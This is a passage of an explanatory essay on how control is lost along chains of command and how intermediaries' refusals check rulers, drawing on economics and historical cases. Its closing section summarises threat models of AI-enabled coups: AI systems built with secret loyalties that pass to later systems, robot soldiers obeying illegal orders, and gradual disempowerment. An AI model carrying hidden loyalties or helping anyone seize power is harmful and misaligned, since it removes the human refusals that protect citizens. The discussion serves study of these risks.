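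Principals can improve the odds on such tasks through redundancy. If two people independently make each part of the machine, a part is missing only when both fail, and the chance of success rises from 36% to about 95%. This takes forty people instead of twenty, and it helps less if both people work from the same wrong drawing. Testing each part before assembly often takes fewer resources, since a failed part then only delays the work. Secrets are harder to protect through redundancy, because each additional person who knows one might reveal it.

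### Where the loss comes from

Williamson pointed out that some control would be lost even if every subordinate wanted exactly what his superior wanted. As an organisation grows, a boss gives each subordinate less detailed instructions and learns less about what each is doing. Even detailed instructions leave gaps. When Niccol told investors he wanted little notes on cups, he didn't say what a barista should do when there is a queue out of the door. She has to decide for herself, and she may not choose what he would have chosen.

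Intermediaries' own aims widen the gaps. A store manager who thinks the notes are silly has a reason to read the instruction loosely, and one who wants a promotion has a reason to enforce it more strictly than anybody intended. If the company rewards what it can count, such as the share of cups with writing on them, it should expect employees to scribble hastily on many cups. None of this involves refusing an order, which is a separate problem.

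Reports also lose information on their way up. Suppose each manager passes on only half of the bad news that reaches her, because some of it seems minor and some of it makes her look bad. After four such managers, only about 6% of it reaches the top. The economist Kenneth Boulding said in 1966 that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation is, the more likely its leaders are to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

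Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that every organisation must eventually become uncontrollable, even if everyone in it is honest and hard-working. In their simulation, a boss who is slightly misinformed asks slightly wrong questions, and the answers leave her worse informed than before. Their claim is stronger than the support for it. In an early version, the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, and no breakdown occurred. They thought this unrealistic, so they made poor questions do disproportionate damage, and a breakdown followed. They cite psychological experiments in support of the change and admit that the model doesn't prove anything. But they are right that a leader needs good information to notice that her information is bad.

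### Watching people and paying them

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued that supervisors can prevent idleness without checking on people constantly. In a simple version of their model, an employee finds a day of hard work as unpleasant as losing $20, and he loses the day's pay if his supervisor catches him idling. She checks one of her five subordinates at random each day, so an idler has a one in five chance of losing his wage. Hard work is worth his while only if a fifth of the wage is at least $20, so she has to pay him at least $100 a day. With ten subordinates, she would have to pay each of them at least $200.

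At that wage the employee works all day, every day, although his manager checks on him only one day in five. If she faces the same threat from her own boss, she does her job as well, and so does everybody above her. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) concludes that if employees can't tell when they are being watched, the number of levels in the hierarchy doesn't limit the size of the firm. If they can tell, they can work hard during inspections and relax afterwards, and the number of levels may then limit the firm's size.

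The drawback is that $80 of the $100 is an agency rent, since the employee's effort costs him only $20. Calvo and Wellisz also used their model to explain why managers earn more than equally able workers. In a simple version, bosses near the top watch more people than those near the bottom, so they check each subordinate less often and have to pay each one more.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the argument, citing Camacho and White's 1981 mathematical refutation. Even if the argument holds, it answers only part of Williamson's case. The threat of a check makes people work, but it doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the task, and a supervisor with the same misunderstanding will approve the work.

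A principal who can measure results can pay for them, as the owner of the gold mine did, instead of watching the worker, but the worker then bears the risk of bad luck. That risk alone didn't seem to explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. Their explanation is that most jobs contain several tasks, and only some are easy to measure.

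Suppose a barista divides her effort between speed, which the till records, and friendliness, which it doesn't. On a flat wage she is willing to put in six units of effort and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she does as her manager asks and gives three to each. A bonus for every drink she serves raises her effort to eight units, all of which she puts into speed. If the café's benefit is speed plus friendliness, the bonus raises it from 6 to 8. But if customers won't come back for fast service from someone who ignores them, so that the benefit is speed times friendliness, the bonus lowers it from 9 to 0.

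The numbers are invented, and few baristas would stop being friendly altogether. But paying teachers by their pupils' test scores raises the same worry, because they may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. An employer can sometimes avoid the choice by splitting the work so that one person does the measurable tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for a salary. That is harder when the same person has to do both, as when a barista hands over a drink.

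### Sending only the hard problems upwards

A boss can also reduce how much information has to be passed along. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000), production workers learn to solve the easiest and most common problems and pass the rest to specialists who can solve harder or rarer ones. The people higher up answer questions, and nobody needs to tell the workers how to do routine work.

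Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day and can solve nine of them, and a specialist needs half an hour to deal with the tenth. She can support sixteen workers in an eight-hour day. If the workers learn to solve nineteen problems out of twenty, she can support thirty-two. Training workers thus lets each specialist support more of them, which means a message has fewer links to pass through.

Law firms provide some evidence that working through other people is worthwhile. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard studied how US lawyers divide their work and what they earn. They estimated that hierarchies, which let some lawyers apply their expertise through other people's time, raise the industry's output by at least 30%. The figure depends on the economic model they fitted to the data, since no experiment has compared similar lawyers working with and without a hierarchy.

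The arrangement works less well when a worker can't tell that a problem is hard. A junior lawyer who overlooks an unusual clause in a contract won't send it to her boss, because the contract looks routine to her. She also won't ask about a clause she does notice if she expects her boss to think less of her for asking. A leader who sees only the problems others send her has no direct way of learning about the ones they missed.

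### Explaining what an order is for

Military orders can become obsolete within hours. As The Lightning Press' *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)* explains, an enemy may behave unexpectedly, a route may become impassable, and no single person can keep up with all the decisions that combat requires. The U.S. Army therefore uses "mission command", in which a commander tells subordinates what result she wants and why, and they use "disciplined initiative" to decide how to achieve it.

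Suppose a colonel orders a captain to seize a bridge by noon. On the way, the captain learns that the enemy is retreating across a ford two miles upstream. If he knows only the order, he takes the bridge and the enemy escapes. If the colonel also told him that the purpose was to stop the retreat, he can achieve it by going to the ford instead. Williamson's model assumes that nobody corrects an outdated instruction in this way. If knowing the purpose let people recover half of what each link would otherwise lose, *a* would rise from 0.9 to 0.95, and 74% of the original intention would survive six links instead of 53%.

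The historical cases in a later edition of the U.S. Army manual include Ulysses Grant's orders to William Sherman in 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and to damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could get, but left the campaign plan to him. Another case comes from Sicily in 1943, where high winds scattered American paratroopers far from their landing zones. They had lost touch with their commanders but knew roughly what the landing was meant to achieve, and small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they could find.

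An army chooses such cases to teach a lesson, so they are weak evidence of how often initiative goes wrong. Historians usually trace the method to *Auftragstaktik* in the 19th-century Prussian army, but according to an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, loose use of the term has led writers into "a world of choose-your-own-adventure". The method is also difficult to put into practice. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the American army's training command, said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army. Senior leaders blamed mandatory training for taking away junior officers' chances to lead. Subordinates who have never made their own decisions are unlikely to make good ones when they first lose radio contact.

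Mission command also depends on the subordinate wanting what the commander wants. A broad aim lets a loyal officer correct an order, but it also lets a self-interested one justify almost anything. Greiser used that kind of freedom in occupied Poland to propose mass murder.

People of the same rank can also correct one another's mistakes. Henri Fayol, a French mining executive and management writer, called a direct tie between people at the same level a "gangplank". *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* derives Williamson's decay of control from a mathematical theory of how people influence each other, and finds that gangplanks can reduce the decay. If one store manager has misheard the district manager, the others can correct him, and the benefit grows with the number of people who share a boss. But the district manager must keep her influence over the store managers, because those who talk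 to one another can also agree to ignore her.

### Going round the managers

A leader who doubts what his managers tell him can talk to the people below them. Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, argued for this in his essay *Founder Mode* (2024), which he wrote after a talk by Brian Chesky, Airbnb's co-founder and chief executive. According to *What Is Founder Mode* (Blomfield, 2024), Chesky believed that he had lost touch with the details of the product as Airbnb hired more professional managers, and that the company had suffered as a result.

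Graham complained that conventional managers treat each part of the organisation as a "black box", telling the people who report to them what to do without looking inside. He argued that founders who manage this way often end up hiring "professional fakers" who ruin the company, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Amplify the Advantages of Working at a Founder-Led Company*. In founder mode, the person at the top regularly deals with people several levels down. Graham's example was Steve Jobs, who held an annual retreat for the hundred people he considered most important at Apple, whatever their rank.

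Skipping links reduces loss, but a chief executive can do this for only a few people. If *a* is 0.9, someone four links down receives 66% of his meaning when the instruction goes through the usual channels and 90% when he gives it directly. At fifty conversations a week, he would need about 45 years to speak once to each of 117,649 workers.

He may not need to speak to all of them. Chesky asked how a leader can know that people are doing a good job "if you're not in the details", and a few conversations can help with that. A manager who can't predict which of her subordinates will talk to the chief executive next week has a good reason to report bad news herself. Calvo and Wellisz's random checks follow the same logic, but they apply to effort instead of information.

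The main reply to Graham is that he blamed delegation for the faults of people who delegate badly. If a company's managers really are fakers, its first mistake was to hire them. Working Theorys' *on founder mode* agrees that founders should act like founders but calls the complaints about delegation "overfitted", meaning that they fit a few cases too closely to be a general rule. It also doubts that only founders can be involved in the details. Niccol, for example, didn't found Starbucks but took an interest in how many pens it would need.

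Graham's evidence is also thin. He inferred that founder mode exists from the dismay of founders who had tried the conventional way and the success of those who gave it up. He was less likely to hear from founders who interfered in everything and wrecked their companies. In a comment on Tsai (2024), *Founder Mode*, a blog post that collects responses to the essay, a reader makes a better argument for founders, which is that most managers lose only a job when a company fails, while a founder loses a dream. If so, a founder has more reason than a hired manager to find out what is going wrong, though that doesn't make her any better at fixing it.

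Bypassing managers can discourage them and confuse their staff, even when the leader is right about the details. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate puts less work into finding good projects if he expects his superior to overrule him. Similarly, a manager whose chief executive keeps appearing in her team's meetings may reasonably stop preparing for them. An engineer who gets one instruction from the chief executive and a different one from her manager has to guess which of them will follow up.

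## How much the person at the top changes the outcome

Paul Graham, in arguing for founder mode, credits founders with the success of their companies. A growing market or good engineers might have brought some of that success anyway, and the same doubt applies to every ruler and chief executive.

### Why a record is a poor guide

Leaders tend to change when conditions change. When a board dismisses its chief executive, it usually does so after a bad year. Because very bad years are partly bad luck, the following year will probably be better whoever takes over, and the newcomer gets the credit. Good years also keep leaders in office, so those who last will look skilful on average even if nobody has any skill.

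Luck can produce remarkable records over short periods. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, simulated American football leagues in which all coaches were equally good. In 57% of them, at least one coach's first two seasons were as good as the best in the real league's history. Longer records are more informative. Only five of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a record equal to Bill Belichick's first 17 seasons with the New England Patriots, but few rulers or chief executives serve for 17 years.

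### Leaders who died in office

When a leader dies of a heart attack, the timing has little to do with the economy, so Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used such deaths as a natural experiment. Among the leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 77 who had died in office from natural causes or accidents. For 57 of them, they could compare economic growth per person in the five years before the death with the five years after.

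Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. A single case like this could be a coincidence, so Jones and Olken asked whether growth changed more around leaders' deaths than at other times.

In these countries, annual growth had a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about 6 percentage points. Even if leaders made no difference, the gap between one five-year average and the next would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Around the deaths, the variance of that gap (the square of its standard deviation) was 31% larger than luck would predict. If the old and new leaders each account for half of the extra variance, the standard deviation *θ* of a leader's effect on growth is given by

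*θ*² = ½ × 0.312 × (2 × 6² ÷ 5) ≈ 2.25, so *θ* ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year.

A leader better than about five in six others adds at least 1.5 percentage points to annual growth compared with an average one. Over ten years, that would make people about 16% richer. Luck alone would produce a result this strong about 6% of the time on one of the paper's two tests and about 2% on the other. The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero, so new leaders were about as likely to do worse as better.

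The estimate rose to 2.1 points for the 29 autocrats who died, while Jones and Olken detected no effect from the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. The effect was strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties, but there were only nine of them. Inflation also changed unusually after autocrats died, which suggests that they had influenced monetary policy.

This method can detect only differences between a leader and their successor. If a ruling party replaces one loyal official with another who thinks like him, growth may stay the same however powerful the office is. A leader's sudden death can also disrupt an economy by itself, and Berry and Fowler's simulations show that such disruption could be mistaken for a difference in ability. Jones and Olken partly addressed this by leaving out the first two years after each death. The result for autocrats largely held, but for all leaders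 together, one of the two tests no longer gave a clear result.

### Assassins who missed

Jones and Olken left assassinations out of that study because assassins may strike when a country is already in trouble. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), they avoided this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, since the difference between the two is largely luck, as it was with Elser's bomb in Munich.

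"Hit or Miss?", a 2009 paper by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, covers 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt on one failed. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on the country's institutions. An autocrat's survival therefore made a considerable difference, perhaps because his death gave reformers an opening, or because autocrats who survived cracked down on their opponents.

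### Shuffling the terms of office

Deaths in office are rare, so Berry and Fowler devised a test that uses every leader. Suppose a country grows by 5% a year for four years under one president and by 1% a year for two years under the next. The president's identity explains all the variation in growth. If we swap the order of the presidents but keep the lengths of their terms, the second president gets the first two years. The president's identity then explains only 25% of the variation, because the first president's four years now include two with 5% growth and two with 1%.

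A comparison of two presidents can't prove anything, because their terms can be arranged in only two orders. With many countries and leaders, Berry and Fowler could shuffle the terms 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled terms fitted the growth figures better than the real ones. If leaders differ in ways that affect growth, the shuffled terms should rarely fit better.

The shuffling matters because leaders can seem to explain a lot even when they make no difference. American mayors' real terms explained 61% of the variation in employment, but when Berry and Fowler shuffled the terms, the imaginary ones also "explained" 61% on average, largely because some cities consistently do better than others and neighbouring years tend to be alike.

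The table gives some of their results. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the figure in the third column is below 5%.

| Leaders | Outcome | Shuffles that fitted better than the real terms | Estimated share of variation due to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 0.3% | 24% |
| National leaders, lasting autocracies | Economic growth | 5.3% | 23% |
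| National leaders, lasting democracies | Economic growth | 51% | None |
| US state governors | Income per person | 24% | 16% |
| US state governors | Property crime | 3.8% | 18% |
| US mayors | Employment | 43% | 7% |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | 41% | None |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 3.0% | 22% |
| Professional American football coaches | Games won | 1.5% | 21% |
| Professional basketball coaches | Games won | Under 0.1% | 30% |

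Berry and Fowler's results for national leaders closely match those of Jones and Olken, with a leader one standard deviation above average adding about 1.5 percentage points to growth. Berry and Fowler also found a clear effect in countries that had moved between autocracy and democracy.

Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect how their firms perform. They studied nearly 600 large American companies from 1970 onwards and tested nine outcomes, including investment, debt and profitability. Only cash holdings gave a significant result. Even if chief executives had no effect on any of the outcomes, nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of giving at least one significant result by luck. Earlier researchers had reported large effects, but Berry and Fowler argue that they hadn't allowed for trends in a firm's results that would have continued under any chief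 executive.

Sports coaches, by contrast, had a significant effect on games won in all six settings studied, from professional baseball to college basketball. One possible reason, suggested by Alston, Alston and Mueller (2021) in *Leadership and Organizations*, is that they expect a change of leader to matter more in organisations with a smaller or narrower purpose, where the right to make decisions tends to be concentrated. A basketball coach directs a small squad in person, and the main aim is to win. The head of a large company works through several layers of managers, so control loss is likely to be greater.

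The shuffling test has weaknesses too. It assumes that leaders affect results only while they are in office, so if a chief executive builds a factory that pays off after she leaves, her successor gets the credit. The test would often miss an effect that explained only 5% of the variation, though it should usually find one that explained 15%. If leaders are dismissed after bad results, it could also detect an effect that doesn't exist, but in Berry and Fowler's simulations this raised the rate of false alarms from 5% to 8.5% at worst.

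### Chief executives in hospital

By contrast, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon found in *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), using Danish records, that firms' profitability and investment suffered when their chief executives went into hospital. The effect was especially strong in growing firms, family-controlled firms and firms with younger chief executives. They found no similar effect when other senior executives went into hospital.

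Both results could be true, because the two studies make different comparisons. Berry and Fowler compare one chief executive with another, while Bennedsen and his colleagues compare a firm whose chief executive is at work with the same firm when she is ill. If every airline hires competent pilots, swapping two of them makes little difference to safety, but a plane with nobody at the controls will crash. In the same way, good hiring could make chief executives nearly interchangeable even though each firm badly needs one. Berry and Fowler say their result may only mean that firms choose and motivate their chief executives well.

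Most of the Danish firms were also far smaller than the American companies, and in a small firm the chief executive may do much of the important work herself. The effect of her absence then includes the loss of her own work as well as the loss of her direction of others. A short illness also can't show what would happen if somebody else took over for good.

### Which leaders made the difference

Even if leaders matter in general, it is hard to tell which of them were good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) tries to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth, with methods education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. It compares growth under each leader with growth in the same region at the same time and with growth under the country's other leaders, then reduces the estimate of each leader's contribution to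 allow for luck.

If leaders' effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and luck moves annual growth by 5 points, then a leader who serves *T* years should get this share of the credit (ignoring lasting differences between countries):

1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 5² ÷ *T*).

For a leader who spent six years in office, the best estimate attributes 35% of the difference from normal growth to the leader. If growth was 3 points above normal in those years, the leader added an estimated 1.1 points, but the true figure could plausibly be from −1.3 to 3.4, so the leader may even have reduced growth. After twenty years the share rises to 64%. In Easterly and Pennings' simulations, judging leaders by average growth during their time in office led to larger errors than assuming they were all equally good.

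Of the 646 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete data, only 44 had a statistically significant effect on economic growth, 26 of them positive and 18 negative. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, was not among the 44. China's growth was erratic, and it was high under most of its other leaders too.

Autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to make the list. This is consistent with Jones and Olken, because evidence on many leaders together can show that leaders matter even when the evidence on nearly every one of them is too weak to judge. Easterly and Pennings also estimated that leaders' effects vary somewhat more in autocracies, although the difference could be chance. But growth is almost twice as erratic in autocracies as in democracies, which makes any one autocrat's effect hard to detect.

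Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, looked at 661 autocrats who ruled between 1858 and 2010. If growth under them differed only by luck, about 2.5% should have had growth significantly above average and another 2.5% significantly below it. In fact 3.3% were above, which luck could easily explain, but 6.8% were below, too many to be due to luck. They also found that growth fell after the bad autocrats took over but did not speed up when the apparently good ones took power, so the good ones had mostly inherited their growth.

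Rizio and Skali's finding about good autocrats is more convincing than their finding about bad ones. Their main test compared growth under each autocrat with average growth across all countries, so a ruler who inherited a long decline could count as bad for growth. They also identified the bad autocrats by their low growth, which makes a fall in growth after those autocrats took power more likely to appear by chance. The same kind of selection should have made growth seem to rise under the good autocrats, but no rise appeared. Easterly and Pennings, who compared leaders with others in their own country and region, found no surplus of bad autocrats. Outside the established democracies, their list has 15 leaders with positive effects and 13 with negative ones.

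### Control of the government and control of results

Apart from the assassination study, these studies of national leaders mainly measure economic growth. Growth is a demanding test of a leader's power because it depends on millions of people whom no leader directs. A governor can get officials to collect more tax without being able to make the state richer. Berry and Fowler found that the choice of governor affected how much revenue an American state raised, but found no evidence that it affected income or employment.

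Constraints on the leader seem to matter too. Jones and Olken found the largest effects where no party or legislature stood in the leader's way, and neither they nor Berry and Fowler detected an effect on growth in democracies. In selectorate theory's terms, a leader with a small winning coalition has fewer people to satisfy and more room to follow his own ideas, good or bad. But a lack of opponents isn't enough. Jones and Olken found no effect among the 15 leaders who died in the poorest countries, most of whom were autocrats. They suggest that those states may have been too weak to carry out their leaders' wishes, though with so few deaths this is a guess.

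Even a large leader effect doesn't show that the leader personally made the decisions that mattered. Emílio Médici, Brazil's military ruler in the early 1970s, has the eighth-highest score on Easterly and Pennings' list, but people often credit the economic boom under his rule to his finance minister, Delfim Netto. If a minister arrives and leaves with the leader, the growth figures can't separate their effects. Raoul Cédras, who led a coup in Haiti in 1991, has the lowest score. Foreign governments responded with trade sanctions that crippled the economy, so his coup may well have caused the collapse even though he had little control over it.

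## When intermediaries refuse, and what changes if machines replace them

Much of the control a leader loses along a delegation chain is lost while people are trying to obey, or say they are. But sometimes an intermediary understands an order and refuses to carry it out. Hume and La Boétie thought every ruler depends on this not happening too often. Whether a refusal stops an order depends largely on how quickly the ruler can find someone else to carry it out.

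### Replacing one person and replacing hundreds

Suppose a president wants a general to arrest the members of parliament, and each general has a 50% chance of refusing. If the president can ask five of them in turn, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%. A general who refuses will probably delay the arrests by an hour and lose his job. The soldiers are harder to replace. If the plan needs 800 of the 1,000 soldiers in the capital, 201 refusals would stop it, and the president can't train new soldiers by the evening.

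But refusing alone is dangerous, so each soldier watches the others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed that small differences between individuals can decide whether a whole group acts. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to a mutiny. Among 100 soldiers, one might refuse whatever happens, another once he has seen one refusal, another once he has seen two, and so on up to a man who needs to see 99. All of them end up refusing. But if the man who needed to see one refusal needs to see two, the mutiny stops at one man, although the soldiers' opinions have hardly changed. An officer could get the same result by taking the first man away before anybody noticed.

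### A general in Beijing

In May 1989 Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the best units in the Chinese army. On 18 May he left hospital to collect his orders. His superiors wanted 15,000 of his soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles in Beijing by 20 May, to enforce martial law against the protests centred on Tiananmen Square.

People had long said that Xu resisted this order, but the details were unclear until six hours of footage from his secret trial leaked in November 2025, according to *China: No Justice for Tiananmen Massacre 37 Years On* (2026). A transcript, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), gives his version. He told his superiors that a mass political movement needed a mainly political solution, and that the country's leading bodies should discuss it first. He said that battle lines are clear in a war, but here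 good and bad people were mixed together. When they insisted, he answered that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

Xu telephoned the order to his army's political commissar and did not try to stop the army from carrying it out. The commissar testified that Xu had added, "I cannot command. As for who will command, you decide." Xu told the court he had thought the unit should carry out the order but was personally unwilling to take part. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution". Xu had good reason to play down his defiance before a military court, but the prosecutors agreed that he had passed the order on. They said he did so only because his superiors forced him to.

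The army replaced Xu, who later went to prison for five years, and sent the 38th to Beijing under a new commander. Crowds blocked the first columns, and residents brought food and water to stranded soldiers, some of whom began to waver. The leadership pulled troops back and put some of them through ten days of political instruction. On the night of 3 June it sent them in again, and soldiers fired on the crowds. The government counted 218 civilian deaths, while other estimates run into the thousands.

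Another commander, Xu Feng, refused more quietly. The New York Times reported in 2014 that he kept his division in the eastern suburbs and pretended his radio had broken. His men took no part in the violence, but the leadership had brought at least 22 divisions to the capital, so it could proceed without his.

At Xu Qinxian's trial, the prosecutors treated the news of his refusal as a harm in itself. They read out foreign press reports about it and leaflets from Tiananmen Square that called him a "Hero of Democracy". Granovetter's model explains why they cared. Xu's absence made little difference to the operation, but thousands of soldiers who heard about his refusal might have refused too.

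### Leipzig, where no order came

Four months later the East German government openly threatened to use firearms to end the Monday protests in Leipzig, according to *October 9, 1989*, an account by the city's Museum in der Runden Ecke. *9 October in Leipzig* describes rumours of tanks standing by and of an order to shoot. About 70,000 people marched anyway, and 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting for them.

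Civil rights activists had handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence, and some local party officials also called for calm. As the crowd approached the main station, the city's police chief suggested a retreat. According to the Museum in der Runden Ecke, Erich Honecker, the country's leader, could not be reached in Berlin. The acting party chief in Leipzig called Honecker's deputy, Egon Krenz, who promised to call back, but by the time he did, the local commanders had let the march pass.

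No final order to attack reached Leipzig, so nobody there had to refuse one. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the local officials suddenly had real authority over a decision they had expected Berlin to make, and they would have had to start a massacre on their own initiative. DW's *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany* suggests that the size of the crowd overwhelmed the security forces, who had also expected the marchers to be violent. Krenz later claimed credit for the peaceful outcome, which is a reason to be careful with participants' memories of that evening.

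Everyone in East Germany also learned from the march that the state had threatened to shoot and then hadn't. Protests spread across the country, and the party's politburo removed Honecker eight days after the march.

### Moscow, where everybody was watching

On 19 August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, announced that they were taking power. They had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea, and they sent tanks into Moscow. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced them. Soviet television showed him doing so on the evening news. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the parliament, and a few tank crews joined them.

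The plotters planned to storm the parliament the following night with the KGB's Alpha unit, paratroopers and interior ministry troops. Alpha's officers balked, the commander of the paratroopers kept in touch with Yeltsin's side, and each force could see that the others were hanging back. No attack came, and the next day the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city. Many officers described their refusals only after the coup had failed, when a record of defiance was good for a career, so some of these accounts are probably exaggerated.

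The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup formally commanded nearly every armed man in the country. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups are coordination problems, because officers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and so join whichever side they expect to win. Officers could see from a few seconds of footage of Yeltsin on a tank that the outcome was in doubt.

Moscow also ended differently from Beijing partly because the plotters had less time. China's leaders could withdraw, replace a general and try again two weeks later with troops from all over the country, but the Moscow plotters needed particular units to act together on a particular night.

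### How often people go along

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. The best-known evidence on ordinary compliance is Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told 40 men that they were helping with research on learning. Each sat at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts, and was told to give a man in the next room a stronger shock each time the man made a mistake. The man was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards stopped answering. The experimenter had four set replies for participants who hesitated, starting with a polite request to continue and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

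No participant stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 (65%) went to 450. Milgram then varied the set-up. When two other "teachers", also actors, walked out partway through, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end, as Granovetter's model would predict. When somebody else pressed the switches and the participant only helped with another part of the procedure, 37 of 40 continued to the end. A ruler should therefore prefer to give most people small supporting tasks and keep them from seeing anyone refuse.

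Milgram thought that people under authority come to see themselves as instruments of somebody else's wishes. The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants continued because they believed in the research and wanted to help the scientist. Their best evidence is that the reply most like an order worked worst. In Jerry Burger's partial repetition of the experiment, nobody who heard "You have no other choice" carried on. That comparison is a little unfair, because anyone who heard this fourth reply had already resisted three others. But when Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney later gave each participant only one kind of reply, in a much milder task, appeals to the value of science still worked better than orders.

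Others have asked whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) went back to his records and found that those who did were more likely to stop. The 65% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. Haslam and Reicher's account is not reassuring, though, since it implies that a leader with a cause people believe in hardly needs to give orders, which is roughly what Kershaw found in Nazi Germany.

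The historian Christopher Browning studied men who knew what they were doing. On 13 July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp told Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of mostly middle-aged Germans, that they were to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the firing squads got out of it during the day by asking for other duties or slipping away. The rest killed about 1,500 people.

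Trapp did not punish the men who stepped out, so fear of punishment can't explain why the others stayed. Browning emphasised pressure to conform, since a man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records, blamed a hatred of Jews that he thought most Germans shared. They disagreed much more about motives than about how many men shot. Browning's figures come largely from prosecutors' interviews with former policemen in the 1960s. The men had good reason to say they had held back, so the true share of refusers may be lower.

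Even if 20% of the men did refuse, a commander could make up for them by using a quarter more men. Refusing spared those men from killing, which matters a great deal morally, but it saved few if any victims.

### Loyal or competent

A ruler can reduce the risk of refusal by choosing subordinates for their loyalty, but they may be less competent. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) explains why, using a model in which the ruler's enemies may try to recruit his vizier, or chief minister. A competent vizier is better at judging which enemies are likely to win, and so which are worth joining.

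Suppose a rival invites the vizier to join a plot, which succeeds if the rival is strong and fails if he is weak. Either is equally likely. Staying loyal is worth 4 to the vizier, joining a successful plot is worth 10, and joining a failed one costs him 30, since he loses his head. A dull vizier can't tell a strong rival from a weak one. For him, joining is worth −10 on average, so he stays loyal. A clever vizier can tell. He stays loyal when the rival is weak and switches sides when the rival is strong, which is when the ruler most needs him. (The numbers are invented.)

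Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, will hire mediocre people they can trust. This accidentally gives the public some protection, because a ruler with mediocre staff is worse at oppressing people as well as at governing them. It also makes any refusal more dangerous to the ruler, since the people he can't do without are likely to be competent.

### Soldiers and officials who would never refuse

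A machine that was both competent and certain to stay loyal would free rulers from this trade-off. That possibility is central to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They regard people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace those people with systems loyal only to him, then discard even the supporters who had helped him to power.

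The report assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when it was published, including robots that can fully replace soldiers, but it doesn't assume these systems would be blindly loyal by default. In one of its scenarios, a country under threat from a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. The report also describes two less visible routes to a coup. The head of an AI company could have systems built with secret loyalties, which those systems would pass on to later ones they helped design. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or hack into the army's equipment.

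The "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973 shows how the human check often works in practice. President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that same evening. As in Beijing, the leader kept going until somebody agreed. But these refusals were public, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. An AI official would have caused no such scandal if it had obeyed at once, or if it had refused in private and been switched off.

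Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose this check without anybody planning a coup. Governments need their citizens to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight, so they have a reason to care what citizens want. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, each step may look sensible, but that reason weakens. A general strike, for example, would cost a government little if its revenue came from taxing data centres rather than wages. Kulveit and his colleagues also think the changes would reinforce one another, for example because companies enriched by automation could lobby for laws favouring more of it.

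In a working democracy, politicians treat pensioners well because pensioners vote, even though the government doesn't need them to work or fight. But a vote matters only if someone will remove a president who loses an election and won't leave. If that job falls to machines under the president's command, pensioners' votes may no longer protect them.

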